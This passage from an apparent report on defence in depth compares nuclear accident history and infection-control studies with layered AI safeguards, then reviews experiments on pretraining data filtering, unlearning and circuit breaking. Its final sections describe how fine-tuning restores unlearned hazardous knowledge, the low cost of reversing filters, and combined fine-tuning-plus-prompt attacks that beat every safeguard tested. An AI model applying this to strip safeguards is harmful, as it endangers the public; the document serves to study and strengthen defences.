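Afterwards, regulators and plant owners improved training and control-room instruments. They also began to base emergency procedures on symptoms such as falling pressure, so that operators could respond without first working out which accident they were facing. The commission stationed at least two inspectors near every American plant and required regular emergency drills. The industry set up its own oversight body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, within nine months of the accident, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. The commission credits these changes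 with making reactors significantly safer, but it is judging its own reforms. So many were introduced together that the record cannot show how much each contributed.

### Chernobyl, 1986

On 26 April 1986, during a test of a turbine generator at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, a power surge destroyed the plant's fourth reactor. INSAG's second report on the accident, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), identified two dangerous features of the reactor's design. First, in some conditions, when more of the cooling water turned to steam, the nuclear reaction sped up and produced still more steam. Second, the rods that operators dropped into the core to stop the reaction each had a length of graphite below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a fully raised rod started to fall, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Because water also absorbs neutrons, this briefly strengthened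 the reaction there. Nearly all the rods were raised that night. INSAG concluded that the emergency shutdown had probably made the surge much worse, but it could not be certain what had started the surge.

Level 1 had failed years earlier, when the reactor was designed. Level 2 was weak because the instruments monitored the core poorly at low power, when an operator might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour. At level 3, the emergency shutdown increased the danger. The containment around the core could withstand the steam from only about two burst fuel channels. When more burst, the pressure lifted a 2,000-tonne cover plate and tore open the remaining channels. Staff had no time for the accident management of level 4.

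The operators had also run the reactor at half power for about 11 hours with its emergency cooling disconnected. Plant rules allowed this with the chief engineer's approval. INSAG did not think the disconnection affected the accident, but it considered tolerating it for so long a sign of poor safety culture. INSAG had coined that term after the accident for the priority that organisations and their staff give to safety.

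INSAG's first report on Chernobyl, in 1986, relied on Soviet experts, who blamed the accident almost entirely on operators breaking rules. By 1992 INSAG knew that some of those rules had never existed, including a supposed ban on running the reactor below 700 megawatts. It still criticised the operators for changing the test procedure on the spot to run at 200 megawatts when they could not reach the planned 700, but it put more weight on the reactor's design and the organisations behind it. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the problem with the control rods in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes, but made none. A 1975 accident at a reactor of the same type in Leningrad had pointed to similar weaknesses, but the staff at Chernobyl did not know what had caused it. The regulator was too weak to resist pressure for production.

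Soviet engineers then modified the remaining reactors of this type. They fitted extra neutron absorbers, changed the fuel, made the shutdown system faster, and required two keys to bypass the emergency protection. INSAG relied on information from others for its account of these changes, as it had for its mistaken account of the operators.

### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

The third accident began with a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan on 11 March 2011. The three operating reactors at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down. The 2015 report by the IAEA's director general found no sign that the shaking had damaged the main safety features, because the designers had allowed generous margins for earthquakes, though not for floods.

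A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down because it keeps producing heat, and nearly all the means of cooling and control at these reactors depended on electricity. The earthquake cut the power lines to the site, and the tsunami then wrecked most of the backup supply. Equipment at levels 1, 2 and 3 failed together. Level 4 was the operators' next fallback, but they had no power, few working instruments and inadequate procedures. In the beta-factor model's terms, almost all the failures had a shared cause. Three cores melted, hydrogen exploded in three reactor buildings, and the containments of the three melted reactors failed.

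That left level 5, the outermost level, which can reduce people's exposure to radiation but also does them serious harm. The authorities evacuated everyone within 20 kilometres and people in some areas further away. The number of evacuees peaked at 160,000, according to the International House of Japan (2026), and many faced hardship, bullying and discrimination in the places they moved to.

TEPCO had some warning that a tsunami could be this large. Before the accident, its trial calculations using an earthquake model proposed by a government research body in 2002 gave flood levels similar to those of 2011. TEPCO was still studying the results when the tsunami struck, and had added no further protection. Japanese regulations did not require plants to reassess such hazards regularly.

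Other plants on the coast survived the same tsunami. *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* describes how workers at Fukushima Daini, a nearby plant, restored power with replacement cables and brought in new pump motors by helicopter. At Fukushima Daiichi, operators kept the fifth reactor under control with power from a diesel generator at the sixth. These cases suggest that one surviving power source can make a large difference, but the comparison is imperfect because the wave did not hit every plant equally hard and the fifth reactor was already shut down for planned work.

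By 2014, governments reported that their plants had added ways to cope with long losses of power and cooling, reassessed natural hazards, and prepared for accidents at several reactors at once. *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) explains that the IAEA also put more emphasis on keeping levels 3 and 4 independent. Level 4 includes dealing with a core that has melted because level 3 failed, so if both levels rely on the same pump or power supply, its failure could disable both.

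### Institutions as layers

Nobody had fixed a known weakness at Fukushima, and more equipment would not have addressed the reasons. Japan had an advanced industry and an experienced regulator, and international reviewers had examined its regulatory system in 2007. The IAEA's *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems* (INSAG-27), published in 2017, points to a belief they all shared that Japanese plants were safe. As a result, it says, staff did not challenge their managers enough, the regulator did not challenge the company enough, and outsiders did not challenge either of them. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *a manmade accident*, an investigation commissioned by Japan's parliament went further and described the relationship between TEPCO and the regulator as "regulatory capture", meaning that a regulator has come to serve the company it oversees.

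Weightman (2013) had already called this a common-cause failure in *Fukushima*, a set of conference slides. Technical safeguards can be physically independent of each other and still depend on the same organisations to choose the design basis, pay for repairs and take warnings seriously. If those organisations share a blind spot, it can weaken all the levels at once. Weightman later belonged to the group that issued INSAG-27, so the two documents should not count as separate confirmations.

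INSAG's remedy is "institutional strength in depth", which applies layering to organisations. The three safeguards are the industry, the regulator and the stakeholders, who include workers, neighbours, parliament, campaigners and the press. If the industry neglects safety, the regulator can stop a plant. If the regulator also fails, stakeholders can apply political pressure. Each should be independent of the others without being isolated, and should welcome challenge. The industry safeguard has further layers within it, from an operator's safety inspectors to reviews by other companies and the IAEA.

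The public cannot check most of the engineering and depends on the industry and the regulator for much of its information. INSAG accepts this, but argues that having to explain decisions in public makes both more careful. It also concedes that people may see peer reviewers as part of the industry, and that reviewers sometimes keep their findings confidential so that everyone can speak freely. The argument is plausible, but INSAG-27 does not measure how often one institution catches what another has missed.

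Having several institutions also creates a risk that each will leave safety to the others. INSAG therefore gives prime responsibility to the operator, the company that holds the licence. The operator must lead its designers, builders and suppliers on safety, and needs enough expertise to judge what it buys. INSAG warns that without that leadership, responsibility spreads along the supply chain until "no single entity feels responsible". The regulator oversees the operator, but prime responsibility for safety stays with the operator.

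Liability law follows the same principle. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 make the operator alone liable for nuclear damage. Victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless, or show whether a faulty valve, a bad design or an operating mistake caused the accident. The operator must hold insurance or other financial security, and the conventions allow a cap on its liability. The operator can recover money only from a supplier whose written contract provides for it, or from an individual who caused the damage on purpose.

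Channelling liability to the operator makes claims simpler and lets each operator insure the whole risk, but it weakens suppliers' financial reason to be careful, which the operator has to restore through contracts and inspections. It also does not guarantee that the operator will take care. Japan had not joined the international nuclear liability conventions in 2011, but its own law made TEPCO solely liable, without limit, and TEPCO still did not act on its flood calculations before the Fukushima accident. Liability beyond what a company can pay adds little deterrence, and the claims exceeded what TEPCO could pay, so the government had to finance the compensation.

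### How much three accidents can show

The accidents show that a single cause can defeat several levels that designers had treated as separate, and one well-documented accident is enough to prove that this can happen. The cause need not look like a typical hazard. It was misleading information at Three Mile Island, a badly designed shutdown system combined with risky operation at Chernobyl, and a flood at Fukushima. At Chernobyl and Fukushima, somebody had identified the danger years earlier.

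Three accidents are much weaker evidence of how often layering works, because investigators study them for the very reason that the layers failed. When level 2 corrects a fault that level 1 let through, there is no accident and usually no famous report. INSAG calls such an event a precursor if it could have led to an accident in other circumstances, and for this reason tells operators to collect and analyse precursors. A fair estimate of each level's value would have to include precursors.

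The number of accidents is also too small to give a reliable rate. If major accidents occur at random at a constant rate and three happen in some period, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number in that period is about 0.6 to 8.8. INSAG's goal for future plants is less than one case of severe core damage per 100,000 reactor-years. To confirm that rate from experience with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 300,000 reactor-years without a case, which would take 400 reactors 750 years. They have to calculate the risk from the failure rates of components instead. But INSAG says such calculations handle common-cause failures, software, some human errors and the quality of organisations badly, and these factors mattered most in the three accidents.

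Comparing the accidents does not isolate the effect of any single layer. The containment at Three Mile Island held, while the weaker one at Chernobyl did not, which supports having a strong last barrier. But the reactors and the accidents were so different that nobody can say how Chernobyl would have ended with an American containment. The effects of later reforms are also uncertain, because designs, training and regulation all changed together.

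### The five levels applied to AI

For general-purpose AI, level 1 covers choosing training data, training the model to behave as intended, testing it before release, and cautious product design, such as giving an AI agent access only to the files it needs. The aim of level 2, as in nuclear power, is to detect small departures from normal use and correct them before they become dangerous. A company can watch for unusual patterns of requests, limit how fast an account can send them, or make an agent ask for confirmation before it deletes anything.

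Level 3 consists of separate safeguards against particular dangers the developer has specified in advance, such as a classifier that blocks instructions for making a pathogen even when the model has started to write them. Level 4 deals with failures those safeguards were not designed to handle. If attackers find a way round the classifier, the developer can close accounts, restrict a feature, return to an earlier model or withdraw the product. As with a reactor, this works only if the tools and procedures are ready beforehand and do not depend on the failed system.

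For AI, level 5 is societal resilience, including the ability of organisations to go back to working without AI. An AI developer controls little of this. A reactor operator does not fully control nuclear level 5 either, since local and national authorities carry out much of the emergency response. The two levels differ in timing, because nuclear level 5 starts after a radioactive release, whereas some resilience measures, such as a DNA supplier's checks, work before any harm occurs.

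Some of the nuclear rules transfer well to AI. A developer that switches off a faulty classifier should not keep offering the risky feature merely because the model still refuses most dangerous requests. A monitor should not share an account system or power supply with the thing it monitors. INSAG's advice on small modular reactors, some of which would contain much less radioactive material than today's plants, is also relevant. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), or INSAG-28, lets designers adjust the measures at each level to the hazard, but tells them to start from all five levels and treat none as optional. It also warns that small reactors sharing a control room or a cooling pool could fail together, as could thousands of products built on one AI model.

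INSAG-28 also anticipates that some buyers of small reactors, such as a town's heating company, might lack the expertise to run them safely, so it asks for a clear division of responsibilities between everyone involved. A hospital or bank that deploys an AI model is in much the same position as the heating company.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI has no agreed design basis. Reactor designers work from a defined list of accidents and have to show that the plant can survive them. AI companies choose many of the dangers they test for, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to list everything that might go wrong. Without an agreed list, nobody can say whether level 3 is strong enough or where level 4 begins. Nuclear engineers have also had trouble with that boundary, and the IAEA still recognises two ways of drawing it. A design basis can also be wrong, as Fukushima's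 was. But a regulator can challenge a written one, and Japan's regulator could have challenged the flood estimates.

AI has no equivalent of a nuclear reactor's licensed operator, a single company that holds the licence, controls the site and can shut the plant down. With AI, several companies in the value chain share the knowledge and the control. Laws divide some duties between them, but no international convention directs all liability claims to one of them. Making the developer responsible for everything would be simple and would suit a model that it runs itself, but it would work badly where a deployer had ignored warnings or a downstream developer had removed the safeguards. INSAG's warning about responsibility that belongs to everyone still applies. A workable arrangement for AI might name one lead actor for each system in use and require suppliers to give it the information and help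 it needs.

Failure rates are also harder to obtain for AI. Engineers can test a pump many times and expect the next pump of the same kind to behave similarly, whereas a classifier's miss rate varies with the requests it receives and may change when the developer updates the model. The items that INSAG found hard to quantify even at a nuclear plant, such as software, human error and common causes, make up most of an AI system. A calculated probability of disaster for AI therefore deserves much less trust than the already uncertain one for a reactor.

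After Chernobyl, engineers knew where every reactor of the same design was and could modify each one. A developer can do the same, and faster, with a model it runs on its own machines, but it cannot find and change every copy of an open-weight model. Releasing the weights therefore removes much of level 4 immediately, so the decision to release them needs the kind of caution that nuclear engineers apply to a vessel whose rupture they could not control.

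Finally, people who attack AI systems search for the weakest safeguard, which a flood does not do. Nuclear plants also prepare for saboteurs, and INSAG suggests that many of its ideas about institutions could apply to nuclear security. But none of the three accidents was an attack, so they provide no direct evidence of how well layered safeguards withstand one.

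## Trials and field studies of layered infection control

In October 2020 the virologist Ian Mackay posted a drawing, *The Swiss Cheese Respiratory Virus Defence*, that applied James Reason's Swiss cheese model to COVID-19. Each slice is a measure against the virus, and Mackay divided the slices into personal and shared responsibilities. The personal ones include keeping a distance, staying at home when ill, wearing a mask and washing one's hands. The shared ones include testing and contact tracing, ventilation and government messaging. Good ventilation protects everyone in a room without requiring them to do anything, unlike a mask, which somebody has to wear.

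Later that month Mackay added a mouse, which stands for misinformation and eats new holes in the cheese. He explained in the Star Tribune's *The Swiss cheese model of pandemic defense* (2020) that someone loudly claiming a measure is useless can erode any of the layers. The usual diagram leaves out this cause of failure, which is common to all the layers.

Neither the drawing nor the infection-control analogy that Bengio and colleagues use for AI contains measurements. To test the effect of combining two measures, researchers would need four groups: one with neither measure, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both. None of the large studies of infection control fully meets this requirement.

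### Why weak measures can stop an epidemic

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects. *The reproduction number of COVID-19 and its correlation with public health interventions* distinguishes the basic number, which applies before anyone is immune or has taken precautions, from the effective number, which changes as people and governments respond. The epidemic grows when the effective number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

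Suppose each infected person infects 3 others on average, and three measures cut transmission by 30%, 40% and 50%. Used alone, they would lower that number to 2.1, 1.8 and 1.5 respectively, so the epidemic would keep growing. Together they lower it to 3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.63. A thousand infected people then infect 630 others, who infect about 400, and the outbreak dies out after roughly 1,700 further infections. With only the 50% measure, the same thousand people would lead to nearly 58,000 new infections in the tenth round alone, unless immunity had slowed the spread by then.

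The weakest measure cuts transmission by only 30%, but it prevents about 80% of the infections that would remain after the other two bring the reproduction number to 0.9. At 0.9, a thousand infected people lead to 9,000 further infections, compared with 1,700 at 0.63. The reduction is this large because every infection the measure stops would have caused others. Most safeguards don't have this advantage; for example, a filter that blocks 30% of the dangerous requests reaching an AI system stops only those requests.

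This calculation also uses the product rule, so it fails if the measures overlap. If the two weaker measures only prevented transmission that the strongest would have prevented anyway, the number would stay at 1.5. For example, closing bars achieves little when everyone already has to stay at home.

### Combined measures in 41 countries

Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, studied 34 European and 7 other countries between January and May 2020. They estimated each country's reproduction number from its confirmed cases and deaths, then related changes in that number to when governments introduced closures and limits on gatherings.

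| Measure | Estimated cut in transmission | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 10 people | 42% | 17% to 60% |
| Schools and universities closed | 38% | 16% to 54% |
| Most non-essential businesses closed | 27% | −3% to 49% |
| Only some high-risk businesses closed | 18% | −8% to 40% |
| Stay-at-home order, added to all the others | 13% | −5% to 31% |

The average initial reproduction number was 3.3, and no single measure would have brought it below 1. Brauner and colleagues concluded that closing schools and universities, closing high-risk businesses such as bars, and limiting gatherings to ten people probably could have done so together. Multiplying the estimates gives a reproduction number of 0.97. All the measures combined cut transmission by 77% (67% to 85%), which would bring the number to about 0.76.

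The combined figure is weaker evidence for layering than it looks, because the model assumes that the effects multiply. The figure is close to the product of the separate estimates, so it can't confirm that assumption. The data do give the separate estimates some support, because countries introduced the measures at different times. For an average pair of measures, one was in force without the other on a total of 504 days across all countries. Schools and universities closed at almost the same time nearly everywhere, so Brauner and colleagues could not separate their effects. Stay-at-home orders almost always came when the other measures were already in place, so the table gives only their added effect. Some earlier studies reported a large effect for these orders, but their figure included the effects of several other measures.

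The study is also observational. People may have become more careful on their own, or because school closures made them realise how serious the situation was. *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2*, which covers 170 countries, partly supports the findings. In most of those countries, the reproductive number fell below 1 only after major restrictions. Lifting the restrictions had more varied effects, so other things must have mattered too. The measures Brauner studied all work by reducing contacts, so the estimates cannot show what a government gains by combining different kinds of layer, such as closures with masks or ventilation.

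### The mask trial in Bangladesh

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems because chance decides who receives the measure. In *Impact of community masking on COVID-19*, Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues (2022) enrolled 342,183 adults in 600 villages, matched in pairs. One village in each pair received eight weeks of free masks, reminders from promoters in public places, and encouragement from local leaders. Observers saw 42.3% of adults in these villages wearing masks properly, compared with 13.3% in the other villages.

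The researchers then tested blood from people who had reported symptoms, about 40% of whom agreed to give a sample. In the comparison villages, 0.76% of people had both symptoms and antibodies, against 0.68% in the mask villages. After adjustment, the reduction was about 9%, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 18%. Surgical masks did slightly better than the average, and the result for cloth masks was inconclusive. Since only 29 more people in every hundred wore a mask, the effect of everyone wearing one could be several times larger.

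Chikina, Pegden and Recht (2022), in *Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial*, found almost equal numbers of cases in the comparison villages (1,106) and the mask villages (1,086). The rates differed because staff had enrolled 170,497 people in the mask villages and 156,938 in the comparison villages. The staff seeking consent knew which villages would get masks, and they recorded households as absent 1.4 times as often in the comparison villages.

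This imbalance alone could explain the result only if the 13,559 extra people included almost no cases. Chikina and colleagues accept that such a large difference between the groups may be unlikely. Their stronger point is that the trial tested blood only from people who reported symptoms, and that staff behaviour had already helped produce a 9% difference in enrolment, which masks cannot affect. A modest benefit still seems the more likely explanation, but the trial leaves its size very uncertain.

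Even without these problems, the trial would provide little evidence about combining measures. It compared mask promotion with no promotion, on top of whatever the villagers were already doing. Physical distancing also rose, from 24.1% to 29.2% of the people observed, so some of the benefit may have come from distancing, a second layer that the trial had not assigned. Abaluck and colleagues think most of the benefit came from the masks, partly because nobody kept a distance in the crowded mosques, with or without the promotion. But women there seldom go to mosques, and their infections fell by as much as men's.

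### Bundles against bloodstream infections

Hospitals have tested layering more directly. Patients in intensive care often need a central line, a tube that runs through a large vein to near the heart, and bacteria can follow it into the blood. In *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (2006), Pronovost, Needham and colleagues had staff in 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan, adopt a set of five procedures, known as a bundle. Staff washed their hands, used full sterile drapes and clothing, cleaned the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoided the vein in the groin where possible, and removed lines that patients no longer needed. They used a checklist, and except in emergencies, colleagues stopped anyone who skipped a step.

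After 16 to 18 months, the mean infection rate had fallen from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use. But every unit wanted the programme and chose when to start, so there was no randomised comparison group. The units were also adopting other safety measures, including a programme to improve safety culture. Pronovost and colleagues did not evaluate the five procedures separately, so their result concerns the whole package.

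England tried to repeat the success in more than 200 units between 2009 and 2011, in a programme called Matching Michigan. Infections in adult units fell by about 60%, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*. Because the English units joined in stages, those taking part could be compared with those still waiting to join, which the Michigan design did not allow. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) report in *Explaining Matching Michigan* that the waiting units were improving just as fast. Infection rates were also falling outside intensive care, which the programme did not target.

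The health department had been promoting the same procedures since 2007. Of the 17 participating units that Dixon-Woods and colleagues visited, one transformed its practice, five strengthened work they had already begun, and eleven changed little. These results cast more doubt on what the programme added in England than on the procedures, which many units already knew. Dixon-Woods and colleagues also cite a later randomised trial elsewhere, in which hospitals that used the Michigan programme improved faster than the general trend, so the package probably works where it is new.

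It is less clear whether the bundle's measures need to be used together. Chopra and Shojania, in *Recipes for checklists and bundles*, argue that chlorhexidine and a full sterile drape, by themselves, have produced reductions comparable to the whole bundle's. If so, most of the bundle's success may come from one or two strong layers.

In *Central Line Bundle Implementation in US Intensive Care Units*, Furuya, Dick and colleagues (2011) used a survey of 250 American hospitals to compare full and partial use of the bundle. They estimated that a unit which followed none of the procedures consistently would have 38% fewer infections if it followed one of three (sterile barriers, choice of site, or a daily check) at least 95% of the time. Following all of them brought no detectable further gain. Chlorhexidine showed no benefit, which is hard to reconcile with Chopra and Shojania's argument. But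 only 35 units reported following the whole bundle that consistently, too few to reveal a moderate effect. In a 2016 follow-up, summarised by IVTeam, a website on intravenous care, Furuya's group found that following the entire bundle was the most effective option, though doing even one part very well was still associated with fewer infections. The survey evidence therefore tends to support layering, but it does not come from randomised trials.

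### Counting the layers in American schools

American schools adopted very different sets of precautions during the winter of 2020–21. In *Household COVID-19 risk and in-person schooling*, Lessler, Grabowski and colleagues (2021) used this variation to study whether the number of layers mattered. Their online survey included 576,051 adults with a school-age child at home, of whom 284,789 had a child attending school in person. These adults ticked which of 14 measures the school was using.

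Adults living with a child in full-time in-person school had 30% higher odds of a recent positive test than those whose children stayed at home. Each additional infection-control measure at the school was associated with about 7% lower odds, and the extra risk disappeared when the school used seven or more. A model that used only the number of measures predicted illness about as well as one that treated each separately, though daily symptom screening seemed to help more than the average measure and desk shields less.

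Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing the number of layers. But schools that take more precautions tend to be in places where people are more careful generally, which makes the effect of the schools' measures hard to isolate. Lessler and colleagues adjusted for local infection rates and some personal behaviour, and the result mostly held, but it became less clear when they adjusted for geography and individual characteristics together. They also relied on what respondents believed the schools were doing and did not check whether anyone followed the measures.

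### When the same people skip every measure

The schools survey offers weak evidence that precautions may fail together. Respondents with children in school were also more likely to have recently eaten out or gone to a bar. If people who skip one precaution tend to skip the rest, the gaps in each layer leave the same people exposed.

Suppose, for example, that half the population follows each of two measures, and each measure cuts a follower's chance of catching the virus by 60%. If the two halves overlap only by chance, average risk falls to 49% of what it was. If the same half follows both measures, it falls only to 58%. With a reproduction number of 1.9 beforehand and everyone mixing at random, the reproduction number falls to 0.93 in the first case, so the epidemic shrinks, but only to 1.10 in the second, so it keeps growing. In reality, careless people often spend time with each other,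 which increases the spread further.

Shared measures are valuable partly for this reason, since a school's ventilation does not depend on how careful its pupils' families are. The same problem can arise among institutions. A hospital unit short of staff may rush every step of a procedure, which weakens all the layers at once. Furuya and colleagues tested whether hospitals that followed the central-line bundle were simply better run, or better at making their figures look good. If so, those hospitals should also have reported less pneumonia among patients on ventilators. They did not, which makes it more likely that the procedures themselves mattered.

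### Risk compensation

Risk compensation means taking more risks because one feels protected. The World Health Organization did not recommend masks for the general public until June 2020, partly because it feared they would create a false sense of security. If that fear were justified, adding one layer of protection would weaken another.

In Bangladesh, Abaluck and colleagues found no sign that promoting masks made people less careful. Distancing increased in the mask villages, and the number of people in public places did not change. The villagers seem to have taken the promotion as a sign that the virus was serious. The study is good evidence about the effect of promoting masks on behaviour but weaker evidence about the effect of wearing them, because people who wear masks without a campaign might behave differently. The observers also worked mostly outdoors and could not see who visited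 whom at home.

Chopra and Shojania describe something closer to compensation among doctors. A doctor who has taken steps to prevent a complication is less likely to suspect it and test for it. Units that take fewer blood cultures will find fewer infections, and this may account for some of the decline in England. Here the extra safeguard makes the layers look more effective than they are, though it does not make patients less safe than before.

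Compensation has to be large to cancel a strong measure. If masks cut the risk of each contact by 30%, people would need about 43% more contacts to cancel the benefit. For a measure that cuts risk by 10%, an 11% increase would be enough. Small changes in behaviour can therefore most easily undo the weak layers that are useful near the epidemic threshold. Abaluck and colleagues cite research on seat belts and vaccination in which compensation, if it occurred, did not outweigh the direct benefit.

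### What carries over to AI, and what does not

Cheap, partial measures are also worth having for AI, particularly against common harms that are limited in each case, such as scams or bad medical advice. The surgical masks in Bangladesh cost 13 cents each, and the researchers estimated that the whole programme would cost about $1.50 a person at scale. Some AI misuse also spreads from person to person. When users share a wording that gets past a model's refusals, each person who succeeds with it may lead several others to use it, and modest obstacles could stop it from spreading.

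Coverage matters at least as much as the quality of a layer. In an April 2020 telephone survey, more than 80% of Bangladeshis said they wore a mask; in June, observers saw 26% wearing one, some with their noses or mouths uncovered. Furuya and colleagues found that a written policy on central lines did not reduce infections unless staff followed it nearly every time. An AI company's safety policy deserves the same suspicion, and it is more useful to know what share of a model's traffic passes through a filter, including traffic in less common languages and through other companies' products.

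Counting harms is also a layer of defence, and it needs common definitions. After Matching Michigan, English specialists set up a national surveillance system for infections in critical care because units had differed so much in how they detected and reported infections. An AI developer that trusts its filter may review fewer conversations and so report fewer incidents, much as a doctor who orders fewer tests may report fewer infections.

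Mackay's division between personal and shared responsibilities has a rough counterpart in the AI value chain. But most people want to avoid infection, so they are willing to take the personal measures. In deliberate misuse the user is the threat, so nearly all the work falls to the companies and the state. The comparison with infection is therefore weakest for misuse, and Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind appeals to defence in depth specifically against misuse.

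Viruses evolve, and a new variant may get past a vaccine, but a virus cannot study the layers of protection and choose a way around them, as a human attacker can. The effect of masks in one village is therefore a fair guide to their effect in a similar village next month. An AI filter's miss rate is a less reliable guide to how often it will miss later attacks.

The standard of success differs as well. The three measures that bring the reproduction number from 3 to 0.63 let through 21% of transmission. Public health officials would rightly count that as a success, even though 1,700 more people would fall ill before the outbreak ended for every thousand already infected. Three AI safeguards that let through 21% of requests for help with a biological weapon would be inadequate, because one successful request might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Layers that guard against harms of that kind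 need far lower miss rates than those that are enough to end an epidemic.

AI developers have an advantage over infection researchers because they can send the same set of requests through each safeguard alone, every pair of safeguards and the whole stack without putting patients at risk or asking a village to go without masks.

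## Experiments on training data and model weights

The simplest way to test the earliest safeguards is to train the same model twice, once on ordinary data and once with some of that data removed, and compare the results. Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model gets most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across billions of tokens of text. In post-training, the developer uses much smaller sets of examples to shape its responses. Developers filter data before pretraining and do refusal training, adversarial training and most unlearning afterwards. Each test of a filter needs a new pretraining run, so the public experiments use models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

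### Safeguards added after pretraining

In refusal training, a developer trains the model on dangerous requests paired with refusals. The training data also includes harmless requests with ordinary answers, because otherwise the model might learn to refuse everything. In adversarial training, testers search for wordings that get past the refusals, the developer trains the model to respond correctly to them, and the testers try again. Latent adversarial training alters the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, instead of the wording. It can therefore address weaknesses before testers find wordings that exploit them.

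These methods change how the model uses its knowledge but leave that knowledge in place. Unlearning is meant to remove it. The simplest method is to run training in reverse on hazardous text, so that the model gets worse at predicting it. Another method, representation misdirection, pushes the activations that hazardous text produces towards a random pattern while keeping those for other text mostly unchanged. Circuit breaking similarly trains the model so that hazardous text no longer produces its original activations.

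Unlearning tends to hide knowledge rather than remove it. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on a small number of relevant examples fully restored the forgotten material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues report that attackers could consistently undo earlier tamper-resistant methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Each step adjusts the weights once, after the model has processed a small batch of text.

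This weakness matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's filters and account checks. Protection then depends on how hard it is to remove the safeguards built into the weights. Few developers publish tests of this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identified only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to fine-tune it for harmful purposes before release.

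### How the Deep Ignorance filter worked

O'Brien and colleagues, mostly at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether a model that never learned hazardous material would be harder to corrupt. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They tried to keep out knowledge such as facts about virology and laboratory techniques, which served as a harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons.

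Their filter had two stages. In the first, a language model listed the key terms in 24,453 documents on these subjects, and a program searched all the training data for those terms. About 92% of pretraining documents contained too few of them to need further checking. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on examples labelled by experts and by another AI model read the flagged documents and rejected those that scored above a threshold. Because it read so few documents, it used only 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

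The researchers compared two versions of the filter. The strong filter removed every document the word list flagged, 8.4% of pretraining documents, without using the classifier. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but used the classifier to restore harmless documents in the last 50 billion tokens, where scientific text was more common. This reduced the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%.

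What the models had learned was hard to measure with the standard multiple-choice test, because always picking the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and on it the filtered models did no better than chance. On the ordinary multiple-choice version, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, though circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge slightly more. The filtered models showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

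O'Brien and colleagues also found the filtered models more than ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as models protected only after pretraining. They tested this by training the models on up to 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text, over about 10,000 steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid the protection from circuit breaking, which is added after pretraining, but did not bring back the filtered knowledge. A company that adapts an open model for ordinary business could therefore unintentionally remove this kind of protection.

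The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of reversing this filter at under $100. That assumes the attacker already has suitable text. The test questions and documents that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to create, so good data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power, at least for material that is not already public.

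### When the prompt supplies the missing knowledge

Filtering training data keeps a model from learning certain facts, but the model can still use those facts when they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions they wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The models trained on filtered data answered well when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer. An attacker could supply the missing information by pasting in a paper or connecting the model to a search tool.

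Circuit breaking helped here, because models trained with it often failed to use the answer even when it was given to them. Adding it to filtering also improved resistance to some other attacks, which supports combining different kinds of layers. However, no model, even with both safeguards, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with text in the prompt, a weakness that testing each attack separately would have missed.

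O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document gets limited extra help from the model. That is less reassuring when the person can find a paper but not understand it. The same weakness can be useful when the model runs on the developer's own machines, because the developer could filter the training data for everyone and give only vetted users access to a database of the missing material.

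The researchers also tried training models on documents containing deliberately false biology, expecting this to make the true facts harder to learn. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the models' scores on the hazardous-knowledge test.

### Replications and larger models

Later experiments confirm that filtering works, but the effect varies widely in size. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. The model's score on a hazardous-knowledge test fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, eliminating a third of its advantage over guessing. Its ordinary abilities did not drop significantly.

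They also found that adding a second check can make a filter worse. A large model instructed to flag prohibited content sorted test documents better than their other classifiers. But when they added it to the smaller classifier they had chosen, the combined filter slightly increased the trained model's hazardous knowledge. They suspect this happened because the test documents, which an AI model had written, differed too much from real web pages.

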